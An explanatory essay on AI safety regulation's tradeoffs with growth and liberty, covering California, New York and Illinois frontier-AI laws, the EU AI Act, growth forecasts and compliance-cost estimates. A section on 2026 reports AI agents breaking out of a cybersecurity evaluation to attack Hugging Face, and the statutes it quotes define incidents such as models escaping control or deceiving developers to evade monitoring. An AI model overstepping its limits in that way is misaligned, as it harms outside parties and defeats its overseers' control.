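# Tradeoffs between AI safety regulation, economic growth and individual liberty

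## What do AI safety rules require, and what might they cost?

AI safety regulation consists of binding rules meant to reduce serious harm from artificial intelligence. Most of the dispute over it concerns frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and the few companies that train it. These models learn from a very broad body of data and can then write software, answer questions about chemistry or operate a computer on a user's behalf. Developers hope for large gains from them and worry about large harms. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a policy blueprint from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, covers both in its opening paragraph, which mentions faster scientific discovery and wider economic opportunity as well as cyber offence and biological misuse. A rule that makes the harms less likely may also delay the gains, or restrict what people may build, publish,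 own or use. The dispute is largely about how much delay and restriction to accept in order to reduce the risk of harm.

In ordinary use, a catastrophic risk is the chance of mass death or the loss of critical infrastructure. American state legislators have set a lower threshold. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. California's definition, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, is the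 same. Economists who weigh AI's benefits against its dangers often consider a much larger harm, existential risk, which is the chance of human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control over the future. A cyberattack that a model launches by itself and that destroys $1.1 billion of property would count as a catastrophe under Illinois law, but it would be almost negligible on the scale those economists consider.

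An ex ante rule requires a company to act before harm occurs, for example by testing a model before release. Ex post liability requires a company to pay for harm after it has occurred, as when a court orders it to compensate the victims of its product. An ex ante rule imposes costs on every company it covers, including those whose models would never have hurt anybody. Liability applies only to companies that cause harm, but compensation comes too late for anyone who has died, and no company can pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns. The fines in the new state laws punish violations of ex ante rules. Illinois' attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation when a large developer fails to publish a required document, whether or not anyone has been harmed. The Illinois act creates no private right to sue (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*,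 2026), so victims have to rely on other laws.

### The main rules in December 2026

The European Union has the broadest statute, the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), which bans some uses of AI and sets separate duties for general-purpose models. The EU presumes that models trained with more than a set amount of compute, or processing, pose systemic risk, and it applies heavier duties to them. Its threshold is lower than California's, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). American state laws are narrower. The first was California's SB 53, which the governor signed a year after the legislature passed a stricter bill that he vetoed, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier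 AI Models*. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July; *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) sets out its timetable. At the federal level, there is the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes layer by layer.

| Instrument | Main demands on frontier developers | Start | Binding? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
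| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; for systemic-risk models also evaluation, risk mitigation, serious-incident reports and cybersecurity | August 2025 | Yes | Articles 53 and 55 of the Act |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | January 2026 | Yes | Goodwin; Levi and colleagues |
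| New York RAISE Act | Largely as in California, but with incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 | Yes, once in effect | *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*; Davis Wright Tremaine |
| Illinois SB 315 | File a disclosure statement and report incidents within 72 hours; from January 2028, follow a published framework and hire an independent auditor every year | January 2027 | Yes, once in effect | Illinois General Assembly; Levi and colleagues |
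| White House Accord | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee | September 2026 | No | Business Standard |

In early December 2026, only the rules in the first two rows were binding. In late November, Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie likewise distinguished the concrete duties imposed by American states from the administration's voluntary measures and from several bills in Congress that had not yet become law.

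California's SB 53 is binding, but it lets large developers choose the contents of their own safety frameworks. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it handles catastrophic risk. The company decides, for instance, what level of capability counts as dangerous and what to do when a model reaches it. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) lists breach of the developer's own framework among the grounds for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In effect, SB 53 makes voluntary commitments enforceable. This keeps compliance costs low because companies can build on procedures they already have, but it also means a company can reduce its risk of a penalty by promising less.

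The Accord has no such legal mechanism. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump signed it with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Trump called it "morally binding", according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, and the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing. The Accord has no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. On paper, it still goes further than SB 53 in one respect, because its signatories promise outside evaluation of their controls, which California does not require.

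### Why the question sharpened in 2026

Until 2026, the case for rules that apply before harm occurs rested mostly on what AI systems might one day do. Then AI agents (systems that carry out computer tasks independently) broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems. The Hindustan Times cites a Reuters report of such incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In the best-documented case, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluation group, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Some companies then slowed down. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI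 model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had shelved a release planned for October. Supporters of stricter rules could point to the break-ins, while supporters of lighter rules could point to companies that had slowed down without being legally required to.

The new state laws probably would not have required a report of such a break-in. California and Illinois recognise four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first two are theft of a model's parameters and loss of control over a model, if either leads to death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which presumably means harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If an agent hacked a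 stranger's server and injured nobody, the incident could count only as the fourth kind. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was redrafting a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting.

### Money, delay and freedom

Compliance spending is the easiest cost to see. Under the Illinois act, a large developer must write a framework on ten subjects, review it every year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. It must send the state a summary of its risk assessments for internal use of its models, by default every three months. It must pay an auditor who has no financial stake in the company and give that auditor unredacted documents. It also pays a share of the state's costs of running the scheme. All of this takes time that lawyers, engineers and officials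 could have spent on something else. Fines mostly move money from the company to the state, so adding them to compliance costs overstates what society loses.

Companies above the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws can probably bear the burden of one such scheme. People who favour lighter rules worry more about the combined burden of many. Mondaq (2026) counted more than 1,500 AI bills under consideration in American state legislatures in the first half of 2026, after 150 had become law in 2025. Few of those concern frontier models, but a company that sells one general-purpose product for use in health care, hiring and schools can be subject to many of them at once.

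The effects of delay are harder to measure. In June 2026 Trump signed an order under which federal agencies ask companies for access to advanced models a month before release, to test them for cybersecurity risks. An earlier draft asked for access 90 days before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). In PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, consultant Craig McDonogh says that Trump put off signing the longer version after pushback from industry. The longer window would have given the government three times as long to find flaws, and hospitals, laboratories and criminals would all have waited two more months to use a model.

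A 90-day wait delays each release by 90 days but doesn't slow the pace of progress if the company can keep working on its next model in the meantime. If the company first needs revenue from the release, or needs to learn from how people use it, the delays add up. Regulation can also lead a firm to drop a project or stay out of a market, and nobody can count the cures or products that would have followed. People who stress the burden of regulation therefore have a point when they distrust estimates based only on compliance costs.

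Safety rules can also restrict freedom, and not only for companies. A duty to publish a framework compels a company to speak. A ban on releasing dangerous model parameters would stop a researcher from publishing her work, and a rule that makes developers block certain requests limits what ordinary users can ask. The state laws are mild by comparison, although from January 2027 a large frontier developer may develop or operate a frontier model in Illinois only if it has a current filing and has paid a fee. The same laws also give some employees more freedom. The official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) describes a ban on contracts that stop safety staff from disclosing catastrophic dangers to the authorities, which limits a company's power over its employees and gives them a right to speak.

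Safety rules could also have economic benefits. Daniel Didech, the Illinois bill's sponsor in the state House, compared it with safeguards for cars, electricity and air travel. He told reporters that governments had built these "so everyday people can trust that these technologies are safe", according to the Daily Herald. If he is right, a good rule could speed up AI adoption and partly pay for itself, but this is a hypothesis, and the history of aviation doesn't settle whether it holds for AI.

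### When there is a tradeoff at all

Whether more safety requires less growth or liberty depends on how good the existing rule is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe over ten years is 10 in 1,000 without any rule, and that a government is considering three rules.

| Option | Chance of catastrophe | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 in 1,000 | $0 |
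| Rule A: every AI developer, large or small, files a long report before each release, and nobody checks it | 9 in 1,000 | $4 billion |
| Rule B: developers of the most capable models test them for dangerous abilities and fix what they find | 6 in 1,000 | $2 billion |
| Rule C: as B, and a regulator takes six months to approve each release | 4 in 1,000 | $10 billion |

A government that switches from Rule A to Rule B gets more safety and saves $2 billion, so economists say that B dominates A. Recommending the switch requires no theory about the value of human life, because it involves no tradeoff.

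The choice between Rule B and Rule C depends on how much damage the catastrophe would do. Rule C lowers the risk by 2 in 1,000 more than Rule B and costs $8 billion more. That is worth paying only if the damage would exceed $4 trillion, because 2 in 1,000 of $4 trillion is $8 billion. The same calculation for moving from no rule to Rule B gives a threshold of $500 billion. So a person who puts the damage at $100 billion should want no rule, one who puts it at $1 trillion should want Rule B, and one who puts it at $10 trillion should want Rule C. These three people can agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about the law, though none of them should want Rule A.

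Much public argument wrongly generalizes from one rule or comparison to others. An opponent of regulation adds up the costs of something like Rule A and presents the total as the cost of safety. A supporter shows that Rule B is better than Rule A for both safety and growth, concludes that the two go together, and applies this to Rule C, where it doesn't hold.

The real problem is messier than the table for two reasons. First, if we add a third column for freedom, more rules can be reasonable choices. If Rule B obliged developers to keep some models' parameters secret and Rule A left everyone free to publish, B would no longer beat A on every count, and someone who cares a lot about open research could reasonably prefer A. Second, the figures in the risk column are in practice judgements. Firms have invoices for compliance costs, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to work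 out how much a published framework or an audit lowers their frequency.

New York's RAISE Act shows that a better-designed rule can be hard to tell from a weaker one. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, she objected in a memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments brought the act into line with California's law. Part of that looks like better design, because a company can now prepare one set of documents for both states at little or no loss of safety. But negotiators also removed a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Those changes made the act cheaper for developers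 by requiring less of them.

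## How much economic growth is at stake?

In *Regulating AI*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman cites estimates that AI will add between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth. Over ten years, the low figure would make the economy about 1% larger than it would otherwise be, and the high figure about 10% larger. Furman notes that productivity growth had not yet risen when he wrote.

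Newer estimates cover a wider range. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews many of them and adds a survey of economists and AI experts. Cunningham (2025) compiled a table of forecasts and their assumptions. Further estimates come from *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), written for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, *Will AI be the next growth engine* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, and *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025). The figures below are only roughly comparable because some refer to GDP, some to output per worker or hour, and some to total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined).

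| Estimate | Points added to yearly growth | What drives it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | About 0.07 | Most tasks AI could affect are low-value or hard to automate reliably | Karger and colleagues |
| Penn Wharton (2025) | About 0.15 until 2035 | AI affects 40% of GDP, but the boost later fades | Arnon |
| OECD (2025) | 0.4 to 1.3 | Ten years of adoption in countries whose work is highly exposed to AI | Karger and colleagues |
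| ITIF (2025) | About 1.2 | AI automates 11.7% of the labour market within a decade | ITIF |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | Just under 1.5 | Ten years of gains once most businesses have adopted AI | Cunningham |
| *Scaling Laws* (2025) | About 1.8 | Each year's new models save more time than the last | *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* |
| Korinek (2024) | Productivity growth above 18% in total | AI outperforms most workers at most tasks | Karger and colleagues |

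Acemoglu and *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* use much the same method but reach very different estimates. Both multiply the share of tasks that AI can do by the saving on each task and by labour's share of costs. In the *Scaling Laws* experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, each year of progress in frontier models cut the time a task took by 8%. Projected over a decade, that trend gives an average productivity gain of 175% on the tasks affected. Multiplying this by the 19.9% of tasks that AI can do and the 57% of costs that go to labour yields 20% more output. The calculation applies the saving to every task AI could automate, including those that firms might not find worth automating, so 20% looks more like an upper bound than a forecast.

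The low estimates also have limited bearing on frontier rules. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that they consider only the capabilities of recent models. They measure what society would gain from using roughly today's AI, and society would still get most of that gain if the development of new models stopped.

### Could growth become explosive?

The highest growth forecasts assume a feedback loop. If AI can do research as well as produce goods, extra output pays for more chips, more chips allow more research, and the research raises output again. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu (2024) give roughly even odds of explosive growth (growth far above recent trends) by 2100 if someone builds AI that can broadly replace human labour.

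The main objection is that the slowest tasks hold back the rest. Suppose clinical trials take up half the time needed to bring a drug to market. If AI does everything else instantly but the trials take as long as before, drugs arrive only twice as fast, however capable the AI becomes. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a growth model by Jones and Tonetti in which such bottlenecks slow the acceleration of growth, and another 2026 model in which growth can still become explosive despite them if automation reaches new tasks fast enough.

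Most economists expect much slower growth. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median forecast for US growth was 2.5% a year, against a typical official or private forecast of 2.0%. Economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, and expected growth of 3.5% in that case. The extra percentage point would make the economy 25% larger by 2050. The economists were very unsure, though, and their 80% range for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%.

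*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* attributes the gap between high and low growth forecasts largely to whether people expect human-level AI at all. But Karger and colleagues found that their respondents gave different long-run forecasts mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. If that is right, two experts could agree on what the next model will be able to do and still disagree widely about the cost of delaying it.

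### Growth from building data centres

AI is already visibly adding to growth, but more through construction and spending than through higher productivity. The bank UBS estimated that AI investment, and the extra consumption that followed from rising share prices, accounted for about one percentage point of the US economy's 2.4% growth in the first half of 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US to maintain light-touch AI regulation for economic growth*). UBS expects light regulation to continue, partly because so much depends on AI's promise.

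A data centre adds to GDP while workers are building it, even if nobody finds a good use for the computers inside. It raises productivity later, if customers use it to produce more with the same labour. Investment adds to growth only when it rises, so if companies spent the same amount next year as this year, the contribution would be zero.

Imports complicate the measurement because GDP counts only domestic production. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that Federal Reserve economists put AI's contribution at 0.73 points of the 2.1% annualised growth in the first quarter of 2026, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts. For 2025, TechRadar's *'Basically zero'* reports that Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs called the effect of AI investment on growth "basically zero", since about three-quarters of a data centre's cost goes on imported parts. ING's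 James Knightley attributes about half of year-on-year growth in the second quarter of 2026 to technology investment of all kinds, without subtracting imports. His estimate shows how large the boom is but overstates how much of it Americans produced.

The share-price effect could reverse quickly. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) estimates that GDP growth would fall by about two-thirds of a percentage point if household wealth stopped growing in 2026, which would take a fall in share prices of around 7%. A strict rule on frontier AI that frightened investors could therefore hurt the economy within months. But this loss would differ from giving up productivity gains, because the builders, electricity and money would still exist and other industries could use them over time.

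### What a one-year delay would cost

Suppose AI adds *d* percentage points to growth every year, and a rule delays that boost by one year. Output is then about *d* per cent lower in every later year than it would have been without the rule, because AI's contribution stays a year behind. With *d* = 1, AI would make the economy 10.5% larger after ten years if the boost started on time and 9.4% larger if it started a year late, a gap of about 1%.

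The Joint Economic Committee's *Q3 2026, Advance Estimate* (2026) puts US GDP at $33 trillion, and the table applies the rule to that figure. Present value is what a stream of future losses is worth today. The discount rate is an assumed 5% a year, so a loss of $105 next year counts as $100 now. The last column also assumes 2% growth without AI, while the other columns keep GDP at today's level.

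| *d* | Yearly loss | Present value, ten years of losses | Present value, permanent loss | Present value, permanent loss in a growing economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $33 billion | $0.25 trillion | $0.66 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| 1 | $330 billion | $2.5 trillion | $6.6 trillion | $16.5 trillion |
| 5 | $1.65 trillion | $12.7 trillion | $33 trillion | No finite value |

For a permanent loss, the present value is the yearly loss divided by the discount rate, so a rate of 3% would raise the fourth column by two-thirds. If the economy grows, the loss grows with it, and the divisor becomes the discount rate minus the growth rate. With *d* = 5 the economy grows by 7% a year, faster than the 5% discount rate. Each year's loss is then worth more today than the one before, and the sum never stops rising. At that point the formula is useless. Nobody should read it as proof that a year's delay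 has infinite cost, since interest rates would probably rise along with growth and 7% growth could hardly last for ever. (The *d* per cent shortcut is also slightly off for large numbers: the true gap at *d* = 5 is 4.8%.)

The formula also fails if the boost ends. Arnon expects AI's effect on growth to peak in the early 2030s and then fade almost to nothing, leaving GDP 3.7% higher by 2075. An economy that started a year late would eventually catch up and stop losing output. For forecasts like his, the ten-year column is a better guide than the permanent ones.

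Shorter delays cost proportionally less. If all of AI's benefits were delayed by 90 days, the window in the early draft of Trump's order, the yearly loss at *d* = 1 would be about $81 billion. But a wait before release would not delay all of AI's benefits, because people could keep using existing models.

### Delaying new models and delaying the use of old ones

Requiring approval before release delays new models, and so does pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in frontier capability so that safety work can catch up. Restrictions on AI in hiring, medicine or schools delay the use of existing models. The economic costs of these two kinds of delay can be very different, and one argument for a pause at the frontier relies on that difference. The argument is that businesses use current AI so little that they could keep gaining from it for years during a pause.

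Current AI is under-used. According to a figure cited by the business news site Quartz, 20% of American firms use AI in their operations. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) reports that adoption is rising, but cites two 2026 studies in which firms that had adopted AI still used it lightly. Adoption is higher among workers. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) puts the share of US workers using generative AI at 37% in August 2025.

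ITIF cites a St. Louis Fed finding that AI users save about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week, or 5.5% of their time. If 37% of workers save that much, the workforce as a whole saves about 2%. By this rough calculation, extending the saving to everyone would add another 3.5 percentage points, as much as three and a half years of frontier progress at one point a year. That is probably too high for the way people use AI now, because workers reported the figures themselves, saved time doesn't always become output, and a roofer has less to gain from a chatbot than a lawyer. But firms that reorganised their work around AI might save far more than 5.5%.

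So far the gains from AI have been hard to find in national statistics. Soto and colleagues note that experiments consistently find productivity gains from AI tools, yet the differences between productivity trends in industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI have changed little. They suggest that faster coding, for example, may not raise a firm's output much if the bottleneck is elsewhere. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* warns against crediting AI with the recent rise in US output per hour, because output kept growing at its earlier pace while firms added far fewer hours of labour.

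None of this quite proves that a pause would have little effect on growth. Firms would keep adopting existing models with or without a pause, so those gains don't offset the loss of new models. The size of that loss depends on why firms use AI so little. If they need years to retrain staff and redesign their work, they couldn't do much with a better model next year, and a pause would reduce growth only slightly. If they hold back because current models make too many mistakes, a pause would delay the improvements they need to use AI more.

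There is evidence for both explanations. The history of electric power, which Rinehart (2026) compares with AI in his Senate testimony, supports the first, because the largest gains came only after manufacturers had redesigned their factories around electricity. The *Scaling Laws* experiments support the second, since newer models saved people more time on individual tasks without any redesign of the firm. The economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute seem closer to the first view. They predicted that spending $120 billion a year of federal money to speed up AI research and infrastructure would add only 0.2 percentage points to growth by 2030. A slowdown would not necessarily reduce growth by the same amount, though, and the forecast includes the drag on growth from the tax that would fund the programme.

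The best reply to the under-use argument is that AI could speed up research. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that the effect of faster innovation compounds, because new ideas raise future productivity growth as well as current output. The economists in the survey also thought AI could raise GDP most through scientific research. Furman's list of the harms of slower AI includes cancer deaths from delayed drug discovery, which GDP captures poorly. Low adoption among ordinary firms is weak evidence against these gains, since a small number of laboratories could make the discoveries while most businesses still made little use of AI. But estimates of the gains come from models and expert judgement, and the gains have yet to appear in the productivity data.

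## What have AI and data rules cost companies and innovation so far?

Nobody appears to have measured what a safety rule for frontier AI costs. The best-known figures for the EU AI Act are forecasts from 2021, three years before the Act became law, and they cover duties that companies still don't have to meet. Economists have measured the effects of an older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since May 2018. Several studies found losses, often heaviest among small firms, and the GDPR is probably the main reason some AI models reached Europe late.

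### How rules can slow innovation, and how they can help it

A start-up might make software that helps hospitals decide which patients to treat first. If it must document its training data and pay for an audit before it can sell the product, it has less money for engineers. While it waits for approval, it can't earn money from the product or learn from the people who would have used it. Investors who foresee this may not fund the firm, or its founders may set up in a country without the rule.

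Uncertainty about a rule can do damage even when the final rule is mild. *Making digital regulation work*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the EU's AI Act as an example. The Act's duties for "high-risk" systems (those used for sensitive purposes such as assessing students) were due to start in August 2026. About 35 technical standards were meant to explain how to comply, but most were not expected before the end of 2025 or early 2026, and a firm can need 6 to 12 months to implement one. Firms therefore risked building to the wrong standard if they started early and missing the deadline if they waited. The EU has since postponed the duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

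The same standards could help the start-up once they exist. A hospital can't easily judge whether triage software is reliable, so it may buy from a large supplier it already knows. A certificate that hospitals trust would help a newcomer compete, and a common standard would save it from answering a different questionnaire for every customer. Rules can also prevent accidents that would cause delay. The companies that paused training or shelved releases after the break-ins of 2026 lost time because their safeguards had failed, and a rule that prevented those failures might have saved some of that time.

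Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental regulation leads firms to innovate, and that the innovations can repay some or all of the cost of complying. This idea, known as the Porter hypothesis, could also apply to AI. If a rule obliges an AI company to test its models for dangerous abilities, the company might automate the tests. In the weak version of the hypothesis, the rule leads to the invention. In the strong version, the automated tests also catch so many ordinary faults that the company ends up better off than without the rule. A legislator who expects a safety rule to pay for itself is relying on the strong version. In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) summarise earlier research as giving the weak version some support and leaving the strong one contested.

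### Where the €400,000 and the 17% come from

Critics of the AI Act often cite a cost of up to €400,000 per system or an overhead of up to 17%. Both figures come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which Renda, Arroyo and colleagues wrote for the European Commission.

The 17% figure is based on a hypothetical average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. Staff would need an estimated 343 hours for tasks under the planned rules, such as checking training data and writing instructions for users. At €32 an hour, that comes to about €11,000. Additional staff would cost €12,800, security testing €5,000 and extra data €500. The total, €29,277, is 17.2% of €170,000.

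This percentage doesn't apply to much larger systems. Staff need about as long to read a regulation for a €17 million system as for a €170,000 one, so the percentage overhead on the bigger system would probably be far lower. The estimate also predates the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Neither figure measures the Act's cost to the developer of a frontier model.

The €400,000 instead covers a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing and checking products. Renda and colleagues took their numbers from an expert at the electronics company Philips, who knew what similar rules for medical devices had cost. He considered a firm with 100 employees, one product and no such system. Setting up the system and certifying the product would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and upkeep would add €71,400 a year, mostly for one full-time employee. The first year would cost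 between €264,400 and €401,450. When the researchers presented his estimates at a workshop, six of the 11 participants who responded thought them the most realistic. That is weak support for such a famous number, though the itemised costs look plausible.

The headlines came from a report by Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* also gave the €400,000 as what a typical small or mid-sized firm might pay for one high-risk system. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), from the team behind the original study, objected that Mueller seemed to have applied the 17% to all AI investment in Europe, although the main duties would cover only high-risk systems. It also pointed out that a firm pays the full 17% only if it meets none of the requirements already. A company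 that already tests its software for accuracy, for example, bears no new cost when the law requires those tests.

Their suspicion about the total is easy to check because the original study projects costs year by year. The table adds up the study's EU figures for 2021 to 2025, using its higher forecast of AI investment.

| What the total includes | Cost to the EU, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|
| The 17% on all AI investment | €31.3 billion |
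| The 17% on high-risk systems only, assumed to be 10% of the total | €3.1 billion |
| The same, minus what firms would do without the law | €2.4 billion |
| The same, plus the cost of certifying products | €4.4 billion |

The first row reproduces the €31 billion almost exactly, without including any cost for quality management systems. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller replied that his figure takes account of these systems, and Commission staff answered that most AI companies already have one. His reply doesn't justify the total, since the calculation reaches it without that cost. His point has some merit for small firms, which are less likely to have a system in place.

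Mueller's critics also relied on a doubtful assumption, that only 10% of AI systems would count as high-risk. The conservative MEP Axel Voss asked for a new assessment partly because he thought the definition of high-risk would cover more than that (Voss (2022), in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*). When the German initiative appliedAI surveyed 113 European AI start-ups for its *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), about a third expected their own systems to be high-risk. If that share held for all AI systems, the €4.4 billion in the last row would become about €15 billion, half of Mueller's total. However, the start-ups were guessing how a draft law would classify their systems, and those that feared the law may have been more likely to take part. The survey also found that 16% were considering giving up AI or leaving the EU, but these are stated intentions, and a start-up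 can threaten to move without meaning it.

All these totals leave out costs that could be large. Renda and colleagues excluded fees for outside lawyers and consultants, which are hardest on firms without their own legal staff. They also did not put a figure on delayed market entry, which they called a major opportunity cost. If the hospital start-up expects to earn €50,000 a month from its software, it would lose €300,000 in revenue during a six-month wait for a certificate, about what a new quality management system costs.

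Later debate has largely dropped the caveats. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) repeats the €400,000 and the 17% as upper limits but omits that the 17% assumes a firm meets none of the requirements. In March 2026, The Parliament Magazine published an opinion piece with the €31 billion figure again in its headline, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (2026).

Yew and colleagues identify one reason real compliance spending could fall below every forecast. Firms may arrange their products so that the strict duties don't apply. A company could add a human reviewer to an automated system and argue that the system no longer acts autonomously. If the reviewer approves whatever the software recommends, the company saves on compliance without making the public any safer. The reviewer's salary is also a cost of the law, but it won't appear in any compliance budget.

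### Who bears a fixed cost

A fixed cost takes a larger share of revenue from a small firm than from a large one. Suppose two firms each pay €400,000 to bring a high-risk system to market. That is 20% of annual revenue for a firm that takes in €2 million a year, and 0.002% for one that takes in €20 billion. If both keep a tenth of their revenue as profit, the small firm gives up two years' profit and the large one less than two hours' worth. Even if the large firm paid the full sum for each of 100 such systems, it would spend only 0.2% of its annual revenue.

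The example somewhat overstates the small firm's burden, because a firm with €2 million in revenue is unlikely to have 100 employees. Renda and colleagues estimated €216,000 to €319,000 for a firm of 50, only about a fifth less than for a firm of 100. Extrapolating linearly to a firm of 20 gives roughly €190,000 to €270,000, which would still be 9% to 13% of revenue. The burden also falls after the first year, when upkeep of €71,400 would be 3.6% of revenue. A second product could use the same procedures.

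An established company can therefore lose money because of a rule and still gain an advantage over its competitors. The one-off expense matters less to firms that have already paid it, but the researchers acknowledged that it may deter newcomers from high-risk AI. They added that the effect "should not be overstated" and suggested that small firms share testing facilities and legal advice. Governments can also subsidize compliance, as Singapore already does for testing. A subsidy moves the cost to taxpayers without reducing it, whereas a shared facility can make compliance cheaper overall.

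The American state laws on frontier AI, by contrast, put their heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so those duties don't apply to the firm with €2 million. A fixed cost could still harm competition among large developers if it discouraged a fourth or fifth company from training frontier models. But training one already costs so much that a few million dollars of paperwork is unlikely to deter a company.

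### Which AI models came late to Europe

The evidence on delays is better. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States.

The researchers then used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each of the 68 cases, and tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, especially where companies wanted to train models on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced more problems than text models. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, more than any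 of the other three companies.

In April 2025, the Irish data protection authority announced an investigation into how X uses its European users' public posts to train its Grok models (Slaughter and May's *AI Act deadline missed as EU GPAI code delayed until August*). Other companies facing the same legal risk may hold back similar models until the authority makes clear what the law allows.

Comparing the EU with the UK is informative because the UK kept broadly the same data protection law after Brexit. GovAI attributes the EU's higher rate to more aggressive enforcement and to regulators who took longer to clarify how the law applies to language models. If so, the EU could have avoided some of the delay by applying the law differently, without changing the statute. The two markets also differ in size and language, so the four-percentage-point gap is only a rough guide to the effect of enforcement.

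The 11% rate doesn't measure how much of AI's benefit Europeans lost, because the study counts each release once, whether hundreds of millions of people or a few researchers would have used it. EU users had to wait only once for the model that led Epoch's capability ranking at the time. That model, Claude 3 Opus, reached the EU as a web app 71 days late, though European developers could build applications on it from the first day. Everyone else could use the next-best chatbot, so they lost the difference between the two. But people who needed live video may have had no good substitute.

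The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays, but it had little chance of finding any. Its data cover only the first ten months of the duties for general-purpose models, which began in August 2025 and became enforceable in August 2026, after the data end. Companies may also have avoided delays by complying only in part. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* noted that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released major models in the EU since August 2025 without the meaningful summary of training data that the Act requires. Once regulators can impose fines, such companies might publish the summaries at little cost or hold some models back.

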